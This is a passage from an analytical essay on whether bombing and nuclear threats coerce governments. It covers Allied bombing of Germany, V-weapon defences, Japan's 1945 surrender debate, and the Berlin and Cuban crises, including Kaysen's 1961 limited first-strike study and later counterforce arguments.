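The Survey's morale researchers thought instead that the Allies had used their bombs badly, an explanation that can serve as a reply to Pape. In their view, lighter raids on more towns would have lowered more people's morale for the same tonnage, and with better research and propaganda the effect might have been "perhaps even crucial". This seems optimistic, because the police would still have kept unhappy people from influencing the government's decisions.

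A better objection is that Germany was an unusually hard test. From January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender, so Hitler could not stop the bombing by conceding anything less. Comparisons of actual campaigns also leave out governments that gave in to a threat before much bombing took place, as Denmark did in 1940. Bombing may therefore coerce more often than its record in long wars suggests. But Douhet's prediction still fails, because he expected bombing to work in exactly this kind of war.

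### Thirty missions

Even heavy losses on a single raid usually left most of the bombers flying. The trouble was that they had to keep going back. If a fraction p of the aircraft fails to return from each mission, and the risk is the same every time, then a crew's chance of surviving n missions is

(1 − p)ⁿ

RAF bomber crews normally flew 30 missions in a first tour. If 5 per cent of crews were lost on each mission, about 21 in 100 would finish the tour (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

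A loss of 5 per cent of the bombers on a raid was heavy but not rare. *The Crucible of War, 1939-1945* describes a raid in the spring of 1942 that destroyed 1,425 buildings and killed 312 people, and in which the RAF lost 12 bombers, or 5 per cent of the force. Arthur Harris, the RAF's bomber commander, then gave his crews a week's rest from major raids because of the losses and bad weather. Yearly figures from Lancaster Archive's *Bomber Command Operational Statistics* show that average losses were below 5 per cent.

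| Year | Aircraft dispatched | Missing | Loss per sortie | Chance of surviving 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 22,743 | 475 | 2.09% | 53% |
| 1941 | 32,012 | 923 | 2.88% | 42% |
| 1942 | 35,338 | 1,450 | 4.10% | 28% |
| 1943 | 65,068 | 2,391 | 3.67% | 33% |
| 1944 | 166,844 | 2,770 | 1.66% | 61% |
| 1945 | 67,483 | 609 | 0.90% | 76% |

The last two columns are calculated from the others. They count every crew in a missing aircraft as lost and average dangerous raids on Germany with easier trips such as laying mines. Some raids were far worse than any of these averages. The Americans lost 27 per cent of their bombers in the second Schweinfurt raid, and at that rate only about a fifth of a force would be left after five missions.

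The historian Martin Middlebrook estimated that, of 100 typical heavy-bomber aircrew who served a full cycle with Bomber Command, 24 came through unharmed and 51 died on operations. The Bomber Command Museum Archives reproduce his estimate. The 24 per cent and the 21 per cent above measure different things, since Middlebrook also counts 12 men who died or were seriously injured in crashes in Britain.

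The same formula shows why the attackers had to win the air battle. A 5 per cent loss rate could ruin an air force long before its bombing ruined a country. If 100 bombers fly up to 30 missions each, losing 5 per cent every time with no replacements, they will fly about 1,570 sorties instead of 3,000. At Bomber Command's wartime average of about 2.4 tons a sortie, they could carry at most about 3,800 tons. At the German average of one death for every four and a half tons, those bombs would kill between 800 and 900 people, and the attackers would lose 79 bombers.

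If each bomber had carried an atomic bomb, the same defences would have stopped about five of the first hundred.

### Flying bombs and rockets

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried about a ton of explosive and put no German aircrew at risk. It flew straight and level and could not dodge, but only the fastest fighters could catch it. Basil Collier's chapter *The Flying Bomb*, from the official history of Britain's air defences, describes how the defenders adapted.

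During the first five weeks the defences destroyed just under 43 per cent of the V-1s they observed. Fighters and guns kept getting in each other's way. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the defences, ordered the guns moved from the hills south of London to the coast, and gave the fighters separate areas to patrol. Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, calculates that the move involved almost 1,000 guns and 23,000 people. On the coast the gunners could make full use of new American radar and of shells that burst automatically near their target. Before the move they had destroyed about 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged, and within weeks they were destroying 74 per cent.

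Attacking the launching sites worked much less well. The Allies dropped nearly 98,000 tons of bombs on targets connected with the V-1, more than forty times the weight of explosive that V-1s had delivered to London, but the Germans always had enough ramps to launch the missiles they received. The main V-1 attack ended around the beginning of September 1944, as the Allied armies advanced through northern France.

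Germany launched 10,492 V-1s at Britain during the war, of which 2,419 reached London, according to *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the official history. *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing* puts the number of civilians killed by V-1s at 6,184.

The V-2 rocket, which came next, flew too fast for any fighter or gun to stop. Between September 1944 and March 1945, 1,054 came down on British soil and killed 2,754 people, fewer than three per rocket. Schelling pointed out that the V-2 could reach its targets but carried too small a payload to do enough damage. These attacks also ended when the Allies advanced on the ground, this time into the Netherlands.

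### If four had been atomic

Just after the war, the American strategist Bernard Brodie treated London's best day against the V-1 as a warning. By his figures, 101 V-1s approached England on 28 August 1944, the defenders shot down 97 and only four reached London. He remarked that if those four had been atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought much of the record. Collier also reports that four reached London, but says that 97 approached and the defences destroyed 90. Brodie may have had an early count, or may have mistaken the number approaching for the number destroyed. The discrepancy does not affect his argument, which depends only on the number that reached London.

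On either count, each V-1 had about a 4 per cent chance of reaching London that day. If those chances were independent, an attacker firing 17 atomic missiles would have had an even chance of getting at least one through. The example shows how good a defence against atomic missiles would have to be, although a V-1 could not have carried a 1945 atomic bomb, which weighed more than four tons.

According to TIME's *The Score for Robots*, the British minister Duncan Sandys announced in September 1944 that V-1s had killed 5,817 people in 80 days and that about 2,300 had reached their targets. That is about 2.5 deaths for each V-1 that got through. At that rate, killing 70,000 people, a low estimate for the atomic bomb at Hiroshima, would have taken about 28,000 V-1s reaching their targets.

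The two inputs don't quite match, because Sandys's deaths were for the whole country, while the official table shows 2,340 arrivals in London alone by 5 September. If we count only the casualties in London, which he put at 92 per cent of the total, each arrival killed about 2.3 people and the answer rises to about 31,000 V-1s. If we count every V-1 that got past the defences as an arrival, wherever it fell, it is about 39,000. All these figures assume that later V-1s would have been as deadly as earlier ones, although people could have left the city or spent more time in shelters. Still, any reasonable version gives tens of thousands. At the rate of that summer, 28,000 V-1s would have taken more than two and a half years to reach London.

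Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, argued that the atomic bomb was new mainly because it would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Ordinary explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but before 1945 bombing had produced its results through long campaigns, which depended on battles for mastery of the air and on the fighting on land and sea. The new bomb allowed a few aircraft to do the work of a great air force. Brodie also expected more deaths for the same physical damage, because people would have less chance to reach shelter.

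The European war supports his argument. Hill discovered that his guns were in the wrong place only after five weeks of attacks. Germany used the four months after the second Schweinfurt raid to disperse its factories, and Britain moved many of its children out of the cities. These measures worked because most of the harm had not yet happened.

Brodie noted that an inferior air force could usually reach its targets if it accepted heavy losses. With atomic bombs it might need to do so only once. He thought that if the loser could still retaliate, even the winner of such a war would suffer more destruction than any defeated country in history. He concluded that American forces, which had existed mainly to win wars, must now exist mainly to prevent them. Schelling built on this point twenty years later.

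### The five conditions

Stanley Baldwin was largely right when he said in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Some bombers nearly always did, and nothing could stop a V-2 in flight. But conventional bombers had to get through repeatedly, and the Allies had to defeat the German air force to make that possible.

Allied bombing eventually destroyed or badly damaged about 20 per cent of German homes. This was more than enough to make ordinary Germans want peace, but it did not make Hitler surrender. Germany's attacks on Britain did far less damage.

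The main weakness of city bombing was that it was slow, as the blockade had been. Bomber Command dropped about three quarters of its wartime tonnage in 1944 and 1945. By then Germany was also losing on the ground, so it is hard to say what bombing on that scale would have achieved by itself.

The Allied air forces survived because they could replace their losses and because Germany could not seriously threaten their bases in Britain. Without fighter escort, American bombers had suffered losses over Schweinfurt that were too heavy to continue. Germany kept launching V-weapons despite heavy bombing, but it could not do so after losing the land it launched them from, so an advancing army could still stop this kind of harm.

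The Allies could have stopped the bombing whenever they wanted, so they had the control that coercion requires. But they offered Hitler nothing in return for any concession short of total surrender.

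## Japan, 1945: the atomic bombs came after the military defeat

On 6 August 1945 an American B-29 bomber dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union attacked Japanese-held Manchuria, and later that morning another B-29 bombed Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, while about two million of its soldiers were still in the home islands awaiting an invasion. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since, so the only direct evidence of what a nuclear attack can make a government do comes from these ten days.

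In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling calls the two atomic bombs "the great exception" to the way brute force decided the world wars. The United States gained little militarily by wrecking two industrial cities. It wanted the pain, the shock and the threat of more, and Schelling thought the political target was "the survivors in Tokyo". The damage at Hiroshima supports his view. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey found that the big factories on the edge of the city were almost untouched and could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days.

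Schelling also suggested in passing that ordinary bombing and blockade might have been enough to defeat Japan once military action had brought American aircraft into range, which had taken years of fighting.

### What the United States had already won

The B-29 could attack targets up to about 1,500 miles from its base. The Americans first flew B-29s from China, but these dropped only about 800 tons of bombs on Japan in more than seven months. The Americans needed the Mariana Islands to bomb Japan more heavily, and they had to beat the Japanese navy to take them. They captured the islands in the summer of 1944 and opened the first bomber base there in November. Japan's prime minister, Tojo Hideki, fell from power soon after the loss of Saipan, one of the islands.

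Japan's air defences were weak and got weaker. The Americans lost an average of 3.6 per cent of their planes in the first raids from the Marianas. In March 1945 they switched to low-level night attacks with incendiaries, because Japan had few effective night fighters or anti-aircraft guns. Over ten days they lost 22 planes in 1,595 sorties, or 1.4 per cent. On the morning of 6 August the authorities in Hiroshima sounded an alert but gave the all-clear because so few planes were coming. Most people were not in shelters when the bomb went off.

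Submarines, aircraft and mines had put 8.9 million of Japan's 10.1 million tons of merchant shipping out of action. Oil imports had stopped by April, and the few surviving warships had no fuel. The Survey estimated that, even without bombing, the loss of imports would have cut war production by 40 to 50 per cent by August. Many of the refineries and steel mills that the bombers hit had already run short of oil and ore.

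In *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*, Frank argues that the blockade threatened the population itself. Japan relied on ships to move food between its islands, and about half its people lived in a part of the main island that could not feed itself. With the ships gone, only a modest railway system was left to carry food. On 11 August American commanders made transport their main bombing target, and about two days of attacks could have cut the key railway lines. Germany was far less exposed in 1918 because it grew most of its food and could move it overland.

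The Americans had not beaten the army defending Japan. They planned to land on Kyushu, the southernmost main island, on 1 November, with about three times as many troops as the defenders. Planners had expected six Japanese divisions there at the time of the landing, but by August intercepted messages had revealed fourteen. General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the two sides might soon be equal in number. In May, Admiral Nimitz, the head of the Pacific fleet, had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion.

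Whether the United States had already won depends on which forces protected Japanese civilians. In France in 1914, an army stood between the attacker and the civilians. Japan's cities had relied on the navy, the air force and the width of the Pacific, but by the summer of 1945 none of these protected them. The army could still contest a landing, but it could not stop bombers flying at 30,000 feet.

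### One bomber instead of hundreds

American bombers had already burned down much of Tokyo on the night of 9-10 March 1945. The table compares that raid with the atomic attacks.

| | Tokyo | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planes that dropped bombs | about 280 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of bombs | 1,667 tons | more than 4 tons | more than 4 tons |
| Length of the attack | two to three hours | one explosion | one explosion |
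| Area destroyed | 15 square miles | over 4 square miles | under 2 square miles |
| Deaths | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 60,000 to 140,000 | 40,000 to 70,000 |
| Ordinary B-29 loads needed to match it | – | 220 | 125 |

The number of planes over Tokyo is an estimate based on the average load that month. The Survey gave the lower figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1946. Later estimates are higher, partly because they include people who died of burns and radiation in the following months.

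The Tokyo raid probably killed more people than the Nagasaki bomb and may have killed as many as the Hiroshima bomb. The Survey put the dead and injured in Tokyo at about 185,000, or 111 for every ton of bombs. That rate was higher than even the pre-war British forecasts for London, which proved far too high. The Tokyo raid caught people by surprise in crowded districts.

The 220 bombers that could have matched Hiroshima would have carried 2,100 tons of bombs, or about nine and a half tons each. At the March average of just under six tons, carrying that much would have taken about 360 planes. But the Americans had about 1,000 B-29s in the Marianas by August. In July they dropped 42,700 tons of bombs, about twenty times the amount that the Survey thought equal to Hiroshima.

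Atomic bombs were scarce by comparison. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, says a third bomb would have been available some time after 19 August, and the United States expected to produce seven before 1 November. If each was equivalent to 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, all seven would have equalled about four days of the bombing the air force eventually planned, at 115,000 tons a month.

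This comparison overstates what ordinary bombs could still do, because the bomber crews were running out of cities to burn and people had learned to leave. A later raid destroyed almost half of Yokohama in less than an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people. People had much less chance to protect themselves against the atomic bomb. Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 100,000 people, but only some 400 were inside when the bomb exploded, because the city had not sounded a proper alarm. Almost all of them survived, even those directly under the explosion.

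For the United States in August 1945, then, the atomic bomb was a quicker way of doing something it could already do. It would have made far more difference to a country without 1,000 bombers and command of the air.

### Why Japan surrendered

By the summer of 1945 Japan's leaders knew that they could not win, but they had not agreed to surrender. The cables that Frank describes suggest that Japan was not trying to surrender, although critics of the bombings, whose case FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) summarises, say that it was and that Washington knew this from decoded cables. Tokyo had asked its ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake, to get the Soviet Union to mediate. In July Sato advised that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, and the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, rejected even that. The army's plan, Ketsu Go, was to make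 the invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms.

Six men had to agree before Japan could surrender. They met on the morning of 9 August, after the Soviet attack, and heard about Nagasaki during the meeting. Three would accept the Allies' terms if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and hold any war crimes trials itself. That night Emperor Hirohito broke the deadlock by siding with the first group, but he had to intervene again on 14 August.

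The historian Sadao Asada argues that the bombs shocked these men more than the Soviet attack did. The bombs struck Japan itself and came without warning, whereas the army had thought a Soviet attack possible. On 8 August, before the Soviet Union entered the war, the emperor told Togo that the new weapon made it less and less possible to go on fighting. Frank agrees with Asada about the bomb's importance. He emphasises that the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, said in December 1945 that the government had relied on a decisive battle on the beaches until the atomic bomb convinced it that the Americans would no longer need to land.

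Hasegawa replies that nobody acted as if Hiroshima had changed everything. The six men did not meet for three days, and on 7 August Togo cabled Sato to press Moscow again for an answer. The Soviet attack ended any hope of mediation, and the six met within hours. On 13 August Suzuki warned that if Japan delayed, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, and said that Japan should make peace while it could still deal with the United States. Ward Wilson argues similarly in *The Winning Weapon?* that both of Japan's plans, mediation and a last battle, could still have worked after Hiroshima, but that neither could after the Soviet invasion.

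The three-day delay is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Frank, the army wanted to investigate before it accepted that the bomb was atomic, and the navy's chief of staff doubted that the Americans could have many. The bombing of Nagasaki made that doubt harder to hold. That afternoon the army minister, Anami Korechika, told the cabinet that the Americans might have a hundred bombs and that Tokyo might be next. But he still wanted to fight on, which suggests that fear of the bomb alone was not enough to make the army accept surrender.

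Each side can also quote the emperor. His broadcast of 15 August mentioned a "new and most cruel bomb" but not the Soviet entry into the war. His message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviet entry but not the bomb. Both were meant to persuade an audience, so neither is good evidence of his reasons. Kawabe Torashiro, the army's deputy chief of staff, said in 1949 that the two shocks had come so close together that he could not say which was decisive.

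Robert Pape argues in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that civilian suffering had little influence on Japan's decision to surrender. In his view, Japan's leaders gave up because they realised they could not hold the home islands against an invasion. The blockade had crippled their forces, and the Soviet breakthrough in Manchuria showed how badly even a respected Japanese army would do.

The emperor's complaint on the night of 9-10 August that preparations to resist an invasion were inadequate gives this some support. But the news from Manchuria was probably not bad enough yet. Frank notes that the first reports counted three Soviet infantry divisions when there were fifteen, and missed the main advance from the west. The army's chief of staff told the emperor that night that Soviet entry was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan to defend Japan. American commanders were also becoming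 less confident about the invasion.

Pape's argument about civilians is better supported. Hasegawa notes that American fire raids killed more than 10,000 people in the eleven days before Hiroshima without changing the government's position. But its leaders did worry about a revolt. On 12 August the navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, called the bombs and the Soviet attack gifts from the gods, because they let Japan stop fighting without admitting that trouble at home was the reason. Bombing and hunger may therefore have put pressure on the government indirectly, through its fear of a revolt.

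These accounts have different implications for Schelling's argument. If Asada and Frank are right, the threat of more atomic bombs helped to end the war before anyone had beaten the army in Japan. Suzuki's statement fits the argument especially well, because it describes an army that had become useless for protecting the country. Takashima, a Japanese general, told the Survey much the same about air attack in general, saying that even if the army repelled an invasion, it "could no longer protect the Japanese people from extermination". If Hasegawa is right, a new enemy and a failed diplomatic plan did more to end the war than the bombs did. On Pape's account, the old rule still held, since Japan gave in when it expected to lose militarily.

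Even if the bombs were decisive, Japan had already lost its navy, its trade and control of its skies when they fell. The Survey went further, claiming that Japan would probably have surrendered by 1 November without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. The historian Barton Bernstein has shown that the Survey's own evidence does not support such confidence. Still, nobody can know what the bombs would have done without the earlier defeats. Hiroshima and Nagasaki show how much destruction one plane could cause and how fast, but not that a nuclear power can coerce an enemy that isn't already losing.

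### The five conditions

The Americans could reach Hiroshima with a single bomber because they had already won the war at sea and in the air. The Survey warned in 1946 that an atomic attack without control of the air might face the same problems as ordinary bombing. But it also thought that expecting any defence to stop every plane was rash, and one plane could now ruin a city.

The scale of the atomic bombings was large enough to matter to a government that cared about its people, but the Tokyo raid had been on a similar scale and Japan had fought on for five months after it. Each atomic explosion was over almost at once, but a longer campaign would have been slow because so few bombs were available.

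Coercion requires control, and the United States had more of it against Japan than the Allies had used against Germany. It had published its terms in July, and its reply to Japan's first surrender offer put the emperor under the occupation commander but did not abolish the throne. Japan's leaders could expect the bombing to stop if they gave in, and it did. They were less sure that their own forces would obey, since senior commanders in China and Southeast Asia at first refused to surrender.

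The American weapons were never at risk. Japan could not strike the factories that made them or threaten American cities in return. After testing an atomic bomb in 1949, the Soviet Union became the first opponent that could answer an American nuclear attack with one of its own.

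## The United States and the Soviet Union, 1961-1962: the weaker side could still hurt the stronger

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to negotiate a German peace treaty that would make West Berlin a neutral "free city". In October 1962 he was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. In both crises the United States had many times more nuclear weapons that could reach its opponent than the Soviet Union did, and from September 1961 its leaders had good evidence of this. The United States would probably have come out of a war as the stronger country, but Schelling's argument implies that this would not have protected Americans. Government papers from these years show officials working out whether he was right.

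### The two arsenals

When the Berlin crisis began, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* says that this "missile gap" was a key issue in the 1960 presidential election and that the first reconnaissance satellites helped disprove it. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate from September 1961, sharply cut the estimated number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25.

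Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, counted the weapons each side could have fired at the other's homeland in 1962. The American figures are for early November, at the height of the alert.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 182 | 42 |
| Submarine-launched ballistic missiles | 112 | none |
| Bombers | 1,479 | about 160 |
| Nuclear weapons for use against the other's homeland | about 3,500 | about 300 |

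That is roughly twelve American weapons for each Soviet one. Kristensen and Norris, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, say the Soviet Union may have had up to 500 usable weapons, but it was far behind by any count.

The American weapons were also harder to destroy before launch. During the Cuban crisis the air force kept an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, and scattered 183 shorter-range B-47s to other airfields. Seven submarines, operating mostly from a base in Scotland, carried the 112 Polaris missiles. Soviet bombers would have had to get past American and Canadian fighters, some of them armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles.

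The Soviet Union was much stronger against Western Europe than against the United States. It had more than 550 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, many of them probably aimed at European targets. Even an American government that felt safe at home had to consider what would happen to its allies.

### A first strike with 55 bombers

Under SIOP-62, the American war plan in 1961, commanders could launch nearly 900 aircraft and missiles with an hour's warning. With 28 hours' warning, they could launch about 2,300, carrying some 3,400 weapons. Planners expected the full attack to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population in the first 72 hours. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) adds an estimate of 104 million Chinese deaths. China was on the target list whether or not it had joined the war.

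Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, thought the planned nuclear attack was a poor response to a ground defeat near Berlin. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked whether Kennedy would order it because East German or Soviet troops had thrown back three Western divisions. The attack would also be so large that the Soviets were bound to see it coming, and they would fire back, most probably at cities.

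He proposed planning for a much smaller American first strike, aimed only at the weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which they could fly on to America, and 16 aiming points at missile sites, or 88 targets in all. William Smith, an air force officer who summarised the proposal in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), spelled out the arithmetic. The staging bases could wait for a second wave, which left 62. Of these, 42 lay close enough together for 21 bombers to hit two each, so 41 bombers could do the job:

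88 − 26 − 21 = 41

Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the bombers would drop out or crash on the way, which raised the number needed to 55. They would cross the Soviet border at low altitude, at many points, and drop their first bombs within 15 minutes of each other. He ruled out missiles as too unreliable. If everything went well, the raid might kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens, perhaps a hundredth of the toll expected from the main plan.

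Kaysen called his sketch crude and said how it could fail. There might be more missile sites than anyone knew of, some bombers might already be in the air, and missile submarines might be at sea. He put the number of missile sites at no more than eight, but the United States could target only four of them at the time. He called the assumed losses "quite arbitrary".

Timing was probably a worse problem. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported later that month that Soviet crews needed up to three hours to launch a missile from routine standby, but only five to ten minutes on full alert with the missiles fuelled. Kaysen asked planners to assume that both sides would already be on high alert, so Soviet missiles could have left the ground before the last bombers in the first wave arrived.

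Kennedy took the idea seriously enough to ask his commanders about it. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting on 20 September at which General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bombers, recommended striking first if general nuclear war became inevitable and the United States had located the key Soviet weapons. Lemnitzer defended the existing plan. He agreed that more flexibility was needed but argued that forces that might not survive an attack had to be used quickly. Burr reads this as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's limited strike, and it left Kennedy with only the massive one.

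### Why winning no longer protected the winner

Kaysen estimated that a few megatons landing on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, or 3 to 7 per cent of the population, most of them in New York and Chicago. The lower figure is more than ten times the number of Americans who died in the Second World War.

In the breakdown that Kaysen used, the Soviet Union's long-range bombers and missiles could carry 1,644 megatons in total, with 7 on each intercontinental missile. A strike that destroyed 99 per cent of this would have left about 16 megatons. Two surviving missiles could have killed millions if they worked and hit New York and Chicago.

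A general in 1914 who destroyed 99 per cent of the opposing army would not have worried about the last 1 per cent reaching his capital. By 1961, the number of Americans killed in a nuclear war would have depended mostly on how many Soviet weapons survived and where the Soviets aimed them, even if the winner was clear.

Kaysen's plan for a first strike did not count on destroying every Soviet weapon. He wanted to hold most of the American force in reserve, spare Soviet cities in the first attack, and tell Khrushchev that they would stay safe only as long as American cities did. Even the most careful plan for disarming the Soviet Union therefore depended on persuading it not to use the weapons it had left. Kaysen wrote that it was "a matter of speculation" whether the incentives to hold back would be strong enough or arrive in time. McNamara publicly proposed a similar strategy the following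 June, in the speech that Schelling discussed.

In a paper by the Joint Chiefs, Kaysen found another idea of victory among military planners, who thought of prevailing as coming out ahead of the enemy. He pointed out that by this standard the United States would have won if it lost 30 per cent of its people and the communist countries lost 60 per cent. Under SIOP-62 the expected number of American dead was at least 16 million.

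The secret Net Evaluation Subcommittee calculated such outcomes every year. On 20 July 1961 it briefed Kennedy on an imagined war in late 1963. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of the meeting and interpreted it as a discussion of an American first strike. Fuller documents obtained by the National Security Archive (2014) show that the scenario was a Soviet surprise attack that killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright. The 2014 account is more reliable on this point, though the subcommittee later studied wars in which the United States struck first.

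Its conclusions became gloomier. In 1958 it reported that the "balance of strength" would still favour the United States after a war that killed 50 million Americans. In 1962 it still expected American forces to end up superior. In 1963 it found that neither country could avoid very severe damage and high casualties, even if the United States launched first. Kennedy concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate". The Soviet Union was still behind, but it had enough weapons that its inferiority mattered much less.

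### Second-strike capability

Schelling's argument depends on weapons that survive an attack and can be used to retaliate, but it is hard to judge whether a country has this second-strike capability. The size of an arsenal before an attack is a poor guide to how much of it will survive, and nobody can measure exactly how much damage an enemy would find unacceptable.

According to Wirtz, McNamara's officials defined "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union, for planning purposes, as killing 30 per cent of its people and destroying 70 per cent of its industry. They thought this would take the equivalent of 440 megatons. They wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver that much after a Soviet attack, so that any one of them would be enough if the other two failed.

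The Soviet Union was nowhere near this standard in 1961. Its bombers stood on known airfields, and its few missiles were unprotected and slow to fuel. But its weapons were hard to destroy completely. For SIOP-62, planners calculated an average chance of 87 per cent that at least one weapon would explode at a given aiming point. If an attack had the same chance at each of Kaysen's 16 missile aiming points, and the chances were independent, the probability of hitting all of them would be

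0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.11

That is about one in nine, without accounting for undiscovered sites or missiles launched on warning. SIOP-62 often assigned several weapons to one target, so a raid with only 55 bombers might have done worse.

American doubt therefore partly protected the Soviet Union. The Soviets may have lacked a second-strike capability, but the United States could not be confident of that. During the Cuban crisis American intelligence also credited them with 97 submarine missiles, although Norris lists none that counted.

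An attacker's doubt that it can destroy every weapon is weaker protection than weapons that will certainly survive, and better intelligence can remove that doubt. A side with vulnerable weapons also has a reason to fire early, as Schelling warned. The United States created the same problem when it sent 30 Jupiter missiles to Italy and 15 to Turkey. The missiles were so exposed that they looked useful only for a first strike, and *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (2013) argues that they encouraged the Soviets to attack them pre-emptively. Senator Albert Gore Sr. called them a provocation in February 1961 and wondered how Americans would feel about Soviet missiles in Cuba.

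### Is a disarming strike still conceivable?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that second-strike capability was never as secure as theorists assumed, and that technology is making it even less secure. *The End of MAD?* (2006) modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's nuclear forces and concluded that it might destroy all of Russia's long-range weapons. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) explained why such attacks, which strategists call counterforce, had become easier. By their estimates, an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985, and about an 80 per cent chance three decades later. Better satellites, radar and undersea sensors also make it harder to hide mobile missiles and submarines.

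Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 100 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If each warhead has a 9 per cent chance of destroying its silo, about 83 silos would survive. If greater accuracy raises that chance to 80 per cent, about four would. But the chance of destroying all 100 would still be less than 2 per cent, and four surviving missiles could destroy four cities. The attacker could improve its odds by firing more warheads at each silo or, if the defender waited, by checking which silos had survived and attacking them again.

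Brendan Green makes a historical argument to the same effect in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). If mutual vulnerability had been as secure as the theory held, the superpowers could have stopped competing once each had enough weapons, but they kept competing. The United States built more accurate missiles and tracked Soviet submarines, and Green argues that American officials saw political value in threatening Soviet forces. A Hoover Institution commentary on Brodie's early work makes the simpler objection that having 6,000 bombs rather than 2,000 makes no difference only if neither side does anything to reduce the other's arsenal.

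Robert Jervis, the best-known defender of the idea that nuclear weapons had revolutionised politics, accepted that the situation would be vastly different if one side could eliminate the other's arsenal, as Avey notes in *Tempting Fate*. But he thought leaders who could not rule out devastating retaliation would be cautious. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that the United States was trying to escape an inescapable vulnerability. On this view, the behaviour Green describes may show only that governments did not accept this vulnerability. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter took a similar position on China in *Should the United States Reject MAD?* (2016), advising against trying to keep the ability to limit damage from China's arsenal.

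Much of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Lieber and Press argue persuasively that an arsenal's survival depends on work that a country can neglect or an enemy can overcome. A state with a few dozen missiles in known places has good reason to worry. But an attack is attractive only if the attacker is nearly certain about weapons it can't see, and it can't rehearse the operation against the real enemy. Kaysen's estimates are still a good guide to how much damage a small error could cause.

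Missile defence could change that calculation. In 2025 the Trump administration announced Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole United States. Such a shield could worry Moscow or Beijing even if it could not stop an intact Russian arsenal, because stopping the few missiles left after a first strike would be much easier. The ability to hurt an enemy without defeating it is therefore a matter of degree, but an attacker facing a large arsenal is still far from being able to make itself safe by winning.

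### What the threats obtained

Khrushchev withdrew his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said American retaliatory power was so great that an enemy who provoked it would be committing "an act of self-destruction". The speech could not have caused the withdrawal, but Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. The West kept its position in West Berlin, and the wall stayed up.

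American superiority did not deter Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba, although it may have helped persuade him to remove them. On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of the island. He said he would treat any missile launched from Cuba as a Soviet attack on the United States and would retaliate against the Soviet Union. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take the Jupiters out of Turkey.

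Kennedy and Khrushchev could each be sure that the other was able to hurt his country. At most eight of the missiles in Cuba were ready by the end of the crisis, but one warhead on a large city would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 26 October that if war broke out, neither of them would be able to stop it. The former secretary of state Dean Acheson wanted to bomb the Cuban sites, but what he told colleagues also suggested that a war would be hard to stop. He expected the Soviets to respond by destroying American missiles in Turkey, after which the United States would have to destroy a base in the Soviet Union. Asked what would come next, he said he hoped cooler heads would prevail.

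It is hard to tell what made Khrushchev give way over Cuba. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, but it also had overwhelming conventional strength in the Caribbean and could have invaded the island. It cared a great deal about missiles so close to home, and it offered him concessions. The outcome therefore fits both the view that nuclear superiority wins crises and the view that local military power does.

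### Counting threats and crises

Two statistical studies published in 2013 appear to contradict each other. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. States with nuclear weapons got their way about 20 per cent of the time, and states without them about 32 per cent. After controlling for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more successful.

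In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Each of his 52 observations recorded how one state fared against one opponent. The state with more nuclear weapons achieved its aims in 54 per cent of cases, while the state with fewer did so in 15 per cent.

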